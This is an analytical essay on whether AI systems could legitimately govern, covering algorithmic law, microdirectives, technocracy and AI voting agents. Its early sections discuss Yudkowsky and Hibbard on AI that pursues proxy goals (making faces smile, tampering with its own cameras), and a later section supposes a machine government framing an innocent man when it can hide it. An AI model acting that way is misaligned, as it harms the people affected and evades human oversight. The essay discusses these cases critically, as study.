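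Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) develops the point by distinguishing between telling two things apart and sorting them as the machine's makers would wish. A computer can easily tell a smiley from a face because the pixels differ, but the training pictures may not settle whether both belong in the category "smile". A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. The number of ways to divide those images into smiles and everything else is 2 to the power of that number. A vast number of these divisions would sort every training picture the same way but differ on molecular smileys, which the machine never saw in training.

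Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified every photograph they had held back from training. It then failed the Pentagon's tests, because the researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

In his better argument, he grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser, one that identifies exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix real faces in a permanent smile and start making copies. It still identifies smiles correctly, but the designers gave it smiles as a goal when they wanted the happiness that usually causes them.

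A commenter on the essay, whom another reader identifies as the AI researcher Shane Legg, describes the dispute more fairly than either side does. He agrees with Hibbard that a superintelligent machine would not mistake smiling faces for happy people, but says it could still fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal. A good tax lawyer may likewise understand exactly what parliament meant by a tax relief and use the loophole anyway. Yudkowsky later put it more briefly in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015): "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted".

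Yudkowsky's argument against the 2001 design is stronger than Hibbard's reply. Hibbard shows that the machine would be able to tell a doll from a person, but not that it would have a reason to act on the difference.

By 2004 Hibbard had a better design. One part of the machine would keep learning what counts as a happy human and be rewarded when people agreed with its answers. Another part would learn how to make those people happy. Yudkowsky says the machine would only manufacture things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Hibbard replied on 15 June 2006 that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley is not a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same distinction.

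The arguments are more evenly matched here. In the 2004 design, only people the machine already recognises as human can supply the agreement, so a talking doll would not count unless they accepted it first. But the machine could still alter those people. Another reader of *Magical Categories* suggests a much more plausible disaster than the smileys, in which an AI puts a drug in the water supply that makes everyone profoundly content. Those affected would all be real humans, and if the drug kept working, they would report lasting satisfaction with their lives.

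Even an honest consensus would not settle some cases. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. A machine could not have learned what to do about her from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody then had faced the question. Hibbard's fix for scoring the dead also requires the machine to tell the living from the dead. If it classed a patient like Schiavo as dead, her score would be 0 and nothing it did for her could raise it.

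Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, cites Hibbard's 2001 article and their correspondence, and concludes more generally that people can make a safe superintelligence, but not by giving it a simple goal. He thinks the machine would have to learn human values in full detail. This counts heavily against a short, permanent directive that names happiness and leaves the machine to work out the rest, though it doesn't prove that learning human values must fail.

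### What Hibbard changed

In his reply of June 2006, Hibbard gave up much of the original plan. He repudiated the permanently fixed recognition of emotions and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. He kept collective long-term happiness as the basic goal, but suggested combining people's happiness by a method such as averaging, with more weight on unhappiness, while still counting the dead at the lowest score.

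Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the risk that a machine will deceive itself. If its reward depends on what its cameras show, it can increase that reward by tampering with the cameras. Hibbard proposes defining the goal in terms of the machine's learned model of the world, so that faked images of happy people would not meet the goal.

Hibbard makes his largest concession in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he admits that his 2001 proposal might lead machines "to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". This is close to Yudkowsky's point about real faces. Hibbard's new design tries to prevent it by having the machine build a detailed model of each person as they are now and use that model to score possible futures between 0 and 1. Drugging the water would probably score badly, because most people today would dislike seeing themselves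 drugged, however content they would be by then. The machine also counts only people who already exist, so it cannot improve its result by creating new people who are easy to please.

He also drops strict maximin. He says it might not be politically realistic, since even the most progressive societies help people other than the least contented. He also notes that a dead person at 0 can make it "difficult or impossible" for any action to raise the minimum, which is the problem in the example of the three people. He instead puts each person's score through a curve that rises more slowly as the score gets higher, then averages the results.

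Hibbard does not specify the curve, but (3*x* − *x*²)/2 has the right shape, where *x* is a person's score. Raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the total before averaging, while raising someone from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 0.085. The less happy person therefore comes first when the gains are the same size. Raising the inconsolable man from 0.1 to 0.101 adds only about 0.0014, so he no longer outranks everybody else. The dead contribute 0, so the machine can still compare policies for the living.

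The drawback is that many small gains can now outweigh a terrible loss. On this curve, the death of a person at 0.4 takes 0.52 from the total. If 75 people at 0.8 each gained 0.01, the total would rise by slightly more than that, so the machine would accept the death. A more sharply bent curve would protect her better, but somebody still has to choose the curve, and Hibbard says the protection of minorities depends on that choice.

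The new design also has practical weaknesses. The machine would prepare the view of the future that each modelled person explores, and a small change in what it showed them could change their scores. Hibbard says no computer in this universe could calculate his equations exactly, so a real machine would have to approximate them. He compares the procedure to democracy, but the voters are the machine's models of people, so the cleaner would take part only through a prediction of what she would say. Hibbard calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepts it because he thinks competing AI systems could be more dangerous.

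He also decides against a fixed goal, and would have the machine regularly relearn what people value and redefine its goal to match. He thinks people will change and would regard it as a catastrophe if machines ran their world to serve values they had left behind. He asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

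## Laws generated by machine from a stated goal

Hibbard's designs rank possible futures, but a machine government would also have to turn its directive into specific rules that people can follow. A driver needs to know how fast she may go on a particular road at a particular time, and benefit office staff need to know which month's pay to count. Lawyers and technologists have worked out how a machine might produce such rules, though mostly for goals much narrower than everyone's happiness.

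### Rules that change like software

Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, made the case for "algorithmic regulation" in "Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation", a chapter of the 2013 book *Beyond Transparency*. He complains that governments concentrate on rules and seldom check whether they work. When Gordon Bruce, a former chief information officer of Honolulu, tried to make changes, people in the city government told him the changes were against the law. He asked to see the law, and it turned out to be a policy somebody had introduced twenty years earlier.

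O'Reilly wants legislators to write broad laws that set out "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits". Officials would constantly update the detailed regulations under those laws, as programmers update code. Such a system needs a clear idea of the desired outcome, live measurement of whether it is happening, and algorithms that adjust the rules as new data arrive. Someone must also check periodically whether the algorithms are right. A car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air in a similar way. He thinks central banks are the closest example in government, because they have clear targets, publish their figures and change course when they miss.

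The writer Evgeny Morozov calls this "politics without politics". In *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, he objects that it treats disagreement as something to solve by collecting data, when people often disagree because their interests or ideologies conflict. For example, a saver and a borrower can read the same inflation figures and still want the central bank to set different interest rates.

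The objection is more serious for machine government than for O'Reilly's proposal, which keeps rights and limits in law and lets a legislature change them. He also admits that officials may find new uses for data they collected for one purpose, and he wants the data open to audit. He bases his reassurance partly on competition between search engines, which has no equivalent under machine government.

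### One speed limit in three forms

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which are precise, and standards, which are flexible. "Do not exceed 50 miles an hour" is a rule. A driver knows in advance what it requires, and a camera can enforce it. But 50 is too slow for an empty, dry road and too fast in fog. Legislators could add exceptions, but they would have to think of each one, and drivers would have to remember them all.

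"Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard that can adapt to conditions such as dawn or fog. But a driver may not find out whether her speed was reasonable until a court decides, and another court might have decided differently. James Bernstein argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* (2025) that the US Supreme Court's standards give judges so much discretion that the results are often inconsistent and unworkable.

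The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett think technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, they describe a system in which legislators would state an objective and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", which they call microdirectives. For example, the objective might be to keep road deaths below a certain number. The system would use past data to predict how dangerous each speed is in each set of conditions, then pick a speed limit for a particular driver at that moment and show it on her dashboard as, say, 43. Her instruction would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to her situation as a standard. If fog came down, the limit would drop without any legislator or judge having to act.

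The number of laws grows quickly as more factors are considered. In *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law* (2017), Timothy Robinson imagines an algorithm that sets speed limits using only the hour of the day, three kinds of weather, five kinds of road and three grades of driving record. It would produce 1,080 speed limits (24 × 3 × 5 × 3).

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues almost the opposite in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*. He thinks computing power favours standards and the common law, which judges build up case by case. The main drawback of a standard is uncertainty, which software reduces by predicting how courts will apply it. His approach needs judges to keep deciding new cases so that the software has new material to learn from. Casey and Niblett's approach could work without judges, so it suits machine government better.

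Generating laws by machine still requires somebody to choose the objective. A system told only to minimise accidents would set the speed limit at zero, so the objective must include some value for travel. Suppose a higher limit saves 20,000 drivers two minutes a day each and causes one extra death every ten years. Over those ten years the drivers save about 2.4 million hours, or roughly 278 years. Whether that is worth a life is a value judgement, which Casey and Niblett leave to legislators, who can lose their seats over the answer. A machine government would have to derive the answer from its directive, as it would for parks, pensions and every other subject of law.

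No country has gone nearly so far. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a survey of what very capable AI might do to the legal system, Noam Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft legislation nationally. He also cites experiments in which language models act as judges.

### Vehicles in the park

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park to show how a clear rule can leave some cases undecided. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules their "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result they have not fully decided what they want. For example, nobody has had to choose between a child's fun and other people's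 quiet until a child brings an electric toy car to the park.

Microdirectives answer Hart's first reason well. The system would not need a definition of "vehicle", since it could admit the ambulance, turn away the motorbike and tell the child's father which path to use. The second reason remains, because microdirectives only move the uncertainty from the word "vehicle" to the goal. If the goal is a pleasant park, the system still has to decide how much noise to allow for the sake of a child's fun, and it will produce an answer even if nobody has thought about the question. A judge in the same position knows that she is making a choice and has to defend it. Under machine government, the system would have to settle every such question by interpreting "happiness" and "equality", which are much vaguer than "vehicle".

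Hart also thought that people in a working legal system not only obey its rules but use them as standards for judging their own and each other's conduct. He called this the internal point of view. Kolt asks whether AI agents could ever take this view of human law. Microdirectives would make it hard for humans to do so. If every dashboard shows a different speed limit, a driver can obey her own, but she cannot tell whether the mayor's son is breaking his when he overtakes her at 60, so she cannot complain about it.

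### Fuller's failed king

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal scholar Lon Fuller tells the story of a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. He decides cases one by one without general rules. He keeps his code secret, makes rules that apply to the past, and writes rules that nobody can understand. His laws contradict each other, demand the impossible and change so often that people cannot plan around them. Finally, when he settles on a good code, his decisions as a judge ignore it. Fuller argues that a complete failure in any one of these ways produces something that is not a legal system.

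Eleftheria Papadaki (2025) explains in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?* that scholars call such a list a "thin" account of the rule of law, which undemocratic regimes can satisfy. "Thick" accounts add requirements such as human rights, democracy or equality. Papadaki wants AI to help with the thick kind, for instance by giving citizens with little time better information about proposed policies. A machine government might fail a thick test from the start, so the thin test is fairer to it.

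Kolt doubts that machine-made law would pass even the thin test. He thinks that rules which adapt in real time would be neither general nor public, and so would be an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law. He also thinks that people could not keep up with laws written at superhuman speed.

On generality, Robinson points out that existing law is already tailored, with separate provisions for company directors and for children. He thinks microdirectives differ from this in degree, but by enough to change the character of law and threaten equality before it. Machine learning finds links that no legislator would look for. Lenders have found that people who buy birdseed or felt pads for furniture legs are good credit risks, and researchers have linked risky driving to risky financial decisions. The cleaner from the benefit office might therefore have a lower speed limit if she once paid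 her rent late.

A defender could reply that this treats people equally in a deeper sense. If she is allowed 37 and another driver 43, the two may impose the same risk on everyone else. Equal risk and equal limits are both reasonable ideas of equality, and a directive that mentions only equality gives no basis for choosing between them.

The importance of stable laws depends on what they regulate. A driver needs to know only the current speed limit, so it hardly matters to her that tomorrow's will be different. A baker who signs a ten-year lease needs a rough idea of the rules on ovens, wages and parking for most of that time. "Arbitrary" may be too strong a word for commands that follow from a published goal by a consistent method. But the baker cannot work out those commands himself, so publishing the goal does not help him decide whether to sign.

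Kolt also fears that machines would set impossible standards of care, such as requiring precautions against more risks than a person could track. This seems less likely, at least from a competent machine with the right goal. It would detect that people were failing to comply, and commands that nobody could follow would do little to advance its goal. Kolt also allows that machines might make law more consistent, which would count in their favour on Fuller's list.

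### Commands nobody can explain

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, and Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, are more alarmed. In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023), they imagine people receiving instructions all day about how to cross the street or what they may say online. In their scenario, the system is too complex for anyone to explain, but it detects when a person ignores an instruction, and prosecutors use that as evidence.

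Their breathalyser example is the most convincing part because it concerns a much simpler machine that already exists. American courts have found serious flaws in these devices and their software, but defendants still struggle to get the source code, and the few who succeed have usually fought for years. Someone accused of ignoring a microdirective would have a harder job, because she would need to understand the commands that applied to her, and probably those that applied to other people, before she could show that the system had treated her differently.

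Human judges are not transparent either, since a judge may write down reasons that had little to do with her decision. Even insincere reasons, however, give a defendant something to challenge on appeal. Tests on invented cases may show that a program errs 2 per cent of the time, but they cannot show whether it erred in a particular defendant's case.

Penney and Schneier expect that personal commands from the authorities would make people afraid to speak or act freely, citing Penney's research on the effects of personalised legal threats. They would ban some of the surveillance, require systems that people can understand, and limit automated enforcement to harmless areas of administration. A machine government could not keep to the last limit, because it has no human police or courts to handle the other areas.

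Near-perfect enforcement would also remove a way of correcting bad laws. At present, people sometimes break a law they think is unjust, in protest or to bring a test case. Kolt worries that machines would catch and punish them before they could make their argument. Fewer people would get away with dangerous driving, which is a benefit, but the government would hear less about which of its laws were unjust.

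### When the directive and the law disagree

Rex's last failure, ignoring his own code, causes the most trouble for a government with a fixed directive. Suppose the machine publishes a rule that back pay counts in the month when a person did the work, and the cleaner relies on it and takes extra shifts. If the machine calculates in March that giving her benefit to someone else would do slightly more for happiness and equality, can it stop her payment?

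Each law the machine makes raises the question of whether it can set that law aside when doing so would better serve its directive. If it can, the announced law is only a forecast of what the machine will probably do, and a citizen is unwise to rely on it. If it cannot, the machine must make at least one decision that it calculates will serve the directive less well than an available alternative.

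Most lawyers would say that the machine must keep to its law. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), which deals with turning law into code, treats it as a basic principle that public authorities must act in accordance with the standing law. A machine that may set the law aside for its goal stands above the law. Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes the French philosopher Michel Foucault on a form of power that works by "using laws themselves as tactics". The phrase accurately describes law under an unrestricted directive, where the machine would announce or drop laws whenever that served its goal. Veitch also claims that autonomous AI is already escaping the distinction between legal and illegal, which is hard to accept while courts can still order the companies that run it to stop.

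John Rawls, from whom Hibbard later took his priority for the worst-off, offered a solution in his 1955 article "Two Concepts of Rules". He separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an action within it. A legislator may set up a system of punishment because it benefits society, but a judge sends a man to prison because he broke the law, without asking whether society would benefit in his case. Rawls compares this to baseball. The people who write the rules can ask whether three strikes make a good game, but a batter who asks for a fourth because it would be better on the whole has misunderstood the game.

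This works well when different people make the law and apply it. In a machine government, one system does both under the same directive. Its designers could build a separate judging program that was given only the law, but somebody would have to stop the lawmaking program from interfering with it. Kolt adds that the drafting and judging programs may well share an underlying model, and so have the same values and make the same mistakes.

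Casey and Niblett, quoted by Robinson, give a different answer. They admit that frequent changes in the law may discourage investment, but they expect a smart machine to take this into account. On this view, a ruler that seeks happiness will keep its laws fairly stable because people are happier when they can plan. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values that AI systems should follow, describes predictable and uniform rules as a precondition for large-scale cooperation and a strong predictor of prosperity. The cleaner's benefit would probably be safe, since the gain from taking it away would be tiny and many other claimants would hear about it.

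The philosopher H. J. McCloskey made a harder case well known in 1957. After a terrible crime, a town is about to riot, and the authorities can prevent the riot by convicting a man they know to be innocent. Suppose the machine estimates that a riot would kill ten people and counts the ruin of one innocent man as one death. It also estimates that if the truth came out, the loss of trust in the courts would do as much harm as 500 deaths. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the expected harm of convicting him is 1 + 25, or 26, which is more than 10, so the machine does not convict him. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected harm is only 1 + 5, or 6, and the machine convicts him.

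A machine government would control the police files, the laboratory and the court, so it could probably make discovery very unlikely. It would then respect the law least where it had the most power. Adding equality to the directive doesn't reliably protect the man, because the people who would die in the riot could be even worse off than a prisoner.

Rawls discusses an institution that would allow this, which he calls "telishment". Officials may convict an innocent person whenever they think it best for society. He doubts that anyone could justify it, because nobody would know whether a convicted person was guilty, and everyone would wonder whether they might be next. His argument assumes that people know the institution exists, since a single secret conviction would not frighten anybody.

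But citizens who know the directive would realise that the machine has a reason to frame people whenever it can hide the fact, and they would trust its courts less even if it had never done so. The machine might therefore serve its directive better by committing in advance never to convict the innocent. This is a better reply than Casey and Niblett's because it doesn't depend on the odds of getting caught in each case. It does depend on the machine keeping its commitment during the riot, even though ten people will die as a result.

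Supporters can say that the directive still governs, because it determined the rule. That seems right, and it suggests a more lawful kind of machine government, which would announce changes to its laws publicly in advance and never apply them retroactively. The cleaner could rely on the rule about back pay until the next change took effect. But everyone would have to put up with a bad rule until then, even after the machine had found the mistake.

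The system would also need a safeguard to stop the machine from overriding its own commitment. In a human state, a separate court can quash a conviction. Under machine government, the designers would have to decide at the start which laws the machine may never set aside, and build in that restriction. They could not foresee every case, and when an unforeseen one arose, nobody outside the system would have the authority to interpret the rules.

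## The case for machines that choose the means while people choose the ends

In a middle position between human rule and machine government, citizens decide what their society should aim for, and can change their minds, while machines work out how to achieve it. Casey and Niblett divide the work this way for single laws such as speed limits. The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra extends the idea to most of government.

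### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) argues from three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are. The second is that it should adopt the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies, at least in parts of science, engineering and economics. He concludes that AI should have the power to do so.

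He assumes the third premise without trying to prove it. He imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, which takes in goals and constraints and returns policies that work better than those of human experts. Rigorous tests have turned up no major errors, but nobody can tell how the box reaches its decisions. His nearest real example is the "AI Economist", a program that found taxes which raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy. He doesn't think the AI of 2020 could run a country, and says readers may treat his paper as void until some system can. He also assumes that the machine issues no microdirectives, and he sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of liberty. This is partly why he calls the defence shallow.

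Sætra then considers five political harms. One is that a technocracy would take away much of the political activity that Aristotle thought people need to live well. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, that few citizens take much part in politics now, and that some people would prefer more wealth and leisure. He admits that debating only values might not satisfy anyone who needs to take part in everything.

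A government might also lose legitimacy if citizens no longer helped to make its policies. He answers that citizens would become more equal, since everyone could join the debate about values and nobody could make policy. This is a weak answer, because the subjects of an absolute monarch are equal in the same way. His better answer is WeBuildAI, a project in which ordinary participants helped design the algorithm for a food-donation service. Deliveries became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer.

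Some critics say that a machine incapable of morality should not make decisions that affect human welfare. Sætra points out that this rule would ban self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He would hold people responsible for what the machine does, and he thinks one advantage of a ruler with no moral nature is that nobody can corrupt it. Brake assistance is a somewhat weak comparison for government, though, because everyone agrees that the car should stop.

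He answers the complaint that nobody could understand the machine's reasoning by arguing that politicians already rely on economists they cannot follow and judge them by results. The philosopher John Danaher objects that opacity in today's governments is no excuse for more of it. Judging by results works well for traffic lights, but a pension reform may take thirty years to show its results, and by then the people who lost money will be old.

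The last harm is that nobody would be accountable. Sætra suggests making the system's producers legally liable, or setting up a human council to control the machine. He accepts that few people have the skills to do this, so a country would have to train them first.

His defence also requires that people keep a backup system and be able to intervene, since machine learning can fail when circumstances change suddenly. He gives the example of models trained on normal behaviour that ran into problems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Citizens must also keep democratic control of society's basic values, through a smaller version of today's representative system or through new forms of participation. Under these conditions, humans still make the final decision, so his technocracy is not machine government.

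Sætra would put an AI in office if God had made it. But companies make real systems, mostly for profit, and he grants that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power. In a later essay, *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he is more cautious and warns that the search for technological solutions to democracy's problems might be futile.

### A duty to consult

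A related argument is that governments have a moral duty to consult AI. Officials owe the public the best decisions they can reach with reasonable effort, and trying hard with a bad method isn't enough. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property through incompetent decisions. So a government would wrong its citizens by ignoring AI, but only once engineers had built an ethically robust system that was demonstrably better at political decisions.

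Supporters can cite many human mistakes. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into small schools after research on 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small. The worst ones tended to be small too, because a few pupils can greatly raise or lower a small school's average. A statistician or a statistical program could have caught this. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction beat expert judgment in about half of them and did about equally well in most of the others. These were mainly predictions that somebody could check later, such as a diagnosis.

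A minister with a duty to consult has to ask for the system's recommendation and test her own opinion against it, though she may then reject it. But the reasoning behind this duty can also require her to follow the recommendation. Suppose the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and she overrules it in 20 of the 100. She corrects five mistakes but spoils fifteen good decisions, so the number of right decisions falls from 90 to 80. If officials must use the best available method, she ought to stop overruling the system.

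The calculation assumes that somebody can say which decisions were right. People can check a forecast, as they could with Corcen's steel balls, and the minister should probably defer to the system on forecasts. Since there is no such check for a choice between a benefit and a hospital, a record of accurate forecasts is a reason to listen to the system's recommendation on that choice, but not to obey it.

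Officials may follow a machine's recommendations even when they are free to reject them. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to maximise employment. The clerks responsible for revising these recommendations questioned fewer than 1 per cent of them. The figure does not show whether they agreed with the rest or had no time to read them, but a busy minister could easily fall into the same habit.

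### Whom to move, what to tax and how long to wait

The middle position depends on separating ends, which people choose, from means, which they can hand over to machines. Sætra concedes that "Technical issues are also political", and housing policy shows how much this matters.

Suppose the people of a town vote for a simple end, that everyone should have a decent home they can afford. At present 3,000 families are waiting for one. The machine finds three plans that would house them all:

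| Plan | Wait for a home | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an old estate near the centre, with more flats | 4 years | The 500 households who have to leave it |
| Build on fields outside the town | 9 years | The families on the waiting list |
| Tax existing homes and buy up empty flats | 2 years | Homeowners, including pensioners with large houses and small incomes |

All three achieve the end that the town voted for. The cleaner from the benefit office rents a flat on the estate and can walk to work from there before the buses start. Rebuilding the estate instead of building on the fields would save each waiting family five years, or 15,000 family-years in all, which is 30 for each household that would have to move. Facts about housing can't settle whether that is enough to justify making the cleaner leave. The voters didn't say how bad it is to force someone out of her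 home compared with leaving someone else without one, so the machine has to decide.

The tax would be the quickest plan, but the machine would have to decide whether a widow with a valuable house and a small pension counts as rich. Even its discount rate matters, because the less weight it gives to waiting several years from now, the better the fields look.

The town could give the machine constraints as well as a goal, as Sætra's box allows. A ban on forcing anyone to move would save the cleaner's flat. But people would have to know in advance which constraints they wanted, and most would not think about pensioners in large houses until a plan to tax them appeared. Hart made the same point about the toy car in the park.

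A defender's best reply is to concede that means and ends can't be cleanly separated. The machine could publish all three plans with its forecasts, let the town choose, and treat the choice as part of the end from then on. Once it had learned that the town would rather wait than evict people, it could settle smaller cases without asking. Architects and their clients work this way, since few clients know what they want until they see a drawing. Human planners already make these value judgments, often without admitting it. If the machine had to state how many years of waiting it would accept to avoid one eviction, people could at least debate that number.

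This reply makes the middle position more plausible than Sætra's three premises do. But the machine still decides which plans go on the list. If it finds thirty workable plans and shows the town three, it has made most of the choice. People also do not have time to vote on the thousands of smaller decisions in a housing programme, such as which street loses its trees.

### A software agent for every citizen

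The physicist César Hidalgo thinks software could make up for citizens' lack of time. In *Augmented Democracy*, he proposes that each citizen have a "digital twin", a software agent that predicts how they would vote on every bill before parliament. Citizens answer questionnaires and may add other data, such as what they read and buy. They choose an algorithm from an open market, which compares their data with the text of the bill. They can correct a wrong prediction, switch algorithms or withdraw their data at any time. The system then adds up the predicted votes.

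Hidalgo's evidence that people need this help comes partly from Madrid, a city of millions, where residents could vote on how to spend €30 million of public money. Only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

His design has no fixed directive. A twin's only goal is to vote as its owner would, so if the town turned against evictions in March, the count would change that month. The design also avoids the problem of separating means from ends, because the twins vote on the bill itself, including the tax, the estate and the completion date.

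The philosopher Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, treats Hidalgo's proposal as a plan to replace all politicians. Hidalgo denies that and asks only for unofficial, non-binding trials. Lechterman's criticisms would still apply to a binding version. Besides registering what voters want, politicians negotiate, find experts and use their judgment, and citizens often discover what they think by arguing with each other. Hidalgo hopes the predicted votes would start more arguments. He adds that if 30 per cent of people supported a bill, 25 per cent opposed it and the rest abstained, somebody would have to rewrite it until it had enough support, which seems like work for a politician.

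When he wrote this, Hidalgo thought the technology was not ready. Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a test he first published with Hidalgo and a third colleague in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In most comparisons, the models also predicted choices better than the assumption that people always prefer proposals from their own side's candidate.

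Each twin worked only from a short description of its owner, with details such as age, sex, education and political leaning, so two people with the same description would get the same vote. A twin trained on its owner's choices would probably do better.

The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity across the whole group. Adding one model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent. Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a large count, but only if they are spread evenly. All six models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for people with one, so a parliament of such twins might repeatedly misrepresent the same citizens.

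*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public trial of agents that deliberate as well as vote. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can join discussions by itself, write an opinion for the user, propose a statement the group might agree on, and rank the other agents' proposals. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

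The agents tended to sound alike when they wrote opinions without asking their users. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, although there were only 33 of these.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, and found that a statement that names an actor, a method or a deadline tends to lose some of the agents' support. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten deliberations scored by AI judges, and the judges sometimes disagreed widely. One method aimed for specific statements, which one judge found closer to the agents' views than a plain summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other judge in 87 per cent. The pattern is still plausible, because people in the town who all support decent homes may disagree once a plan names the estate.

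Users could correct anything their agent wrote, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted opinions through the platform's own agents revised one. Low and Duys, who wrote *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, think people don't bother to check when the result won't change anything. They also criticise earlier versions of augmented democracy for giving people no way to correct their twins. This criticism applies to the Brazilian test but not to Hidalgo's proposal.

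People might check more often if the votes counted, but nobody has tried it. If agents like these voted on the housing plan, the cleaner's agent might support rebuilding the estate because people who fit her description usually do, and she might not find out until she had to move out. Low and Duys accept that knowing what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them.

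## The case that machine rule is illegitimate however good its results

A machine that governed well would still need a right to govern. Suppose the cleaner from the benefit office has a neighbour who is much better with money. He may advise her, but he has no right to take over her bank account, even if he can prove that she would end the year richer. Some philosophers think that a government without authority from its citizens likewise has no right to rule, however well it runs the country.

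### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

The American philosopher David Estlund developed this objection to rule by human experts. He sets out an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, that people who judge governments only by results will find hard to resist. The argument is that some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and that in any society some people are better than the rest at recognising the good ones. A government is therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people hold all or most of the power.

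Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics, but denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A state that forces people to obey owes them reasons that they can understand and could reasonably accept. Citizens can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so the state can't justify a decision just by saying that experts made it.

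Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies the objection to algorithms. He expects officials to adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and then to lose track of how they work. He is not worried about computers seizing power. He argues that a procedure for making binding decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Because greater reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either, he concludes that it threatens a government's legitimacy.

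Danaher thinks both procedures and results matter to legitimacy. He finds it unacceptable for a court to reach more accurate verdicts by treating witnesses cruelly, or for a council to make a disastrous decision after giving everyone a respectful hearing.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to show how algorithms reduce understanding. Human storekeepers usually put books with books and DVDs with DVDs, so anyone can find their way around. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item on any free shelf, which reduces waste and speeds up the work. The workers know what the system is for and may well approve of it, but they need the software to direct them to any item. Danaher fears that a government could end up like this by adding one useful program at a time.

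Danaher thinks a state that respects citizens as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, even if they need not follow every step. A defender could reply that if citizens know a program picks out likely tax evaders, perhaps they don't need to know which details it looks at. On Danaher's view, they do need to know, but companies and agencies often prevent this by keeping their programs secret, to protect profits or to stop people from gaming them. Machine-learning systems also form their own rules, which even their programmers often cannot explain. And since each program works alongside many others, a person could understand one and still not know what produced the result.

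One might also blame the programmers rather than the programs. Danaher replies that a system may develop beyond what its programmers understand. If it doesn't, the programmers become the unelected experts that Estlund objected to.

Machine government fails Danaher's test more completely than the systems he mainly discusses, which work alongside officials. If no official can overrule the machine, citizens have no part in its decisions, even if it explains every one of them perfectly.

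But his conclusion is weaker than it first looks. He presents participation and understanding as conditions that a legitimate procedure must meet, but later weighs them against other goods. If they can be outweighed, a machine that ended poverty might be worth their loss. Estlund's objection is stricter, because it holds that no record of success gives an expert the authority to rule.

### Resistance and accommodation

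Danaher considers two responses. The first is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling the systems, roughly as Morozov recommends. Danaher doubts this is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also doubts it is right. For example, an understaffed tax office may need algorithms to catch evasion, and public services suffer when it collects too little tax.

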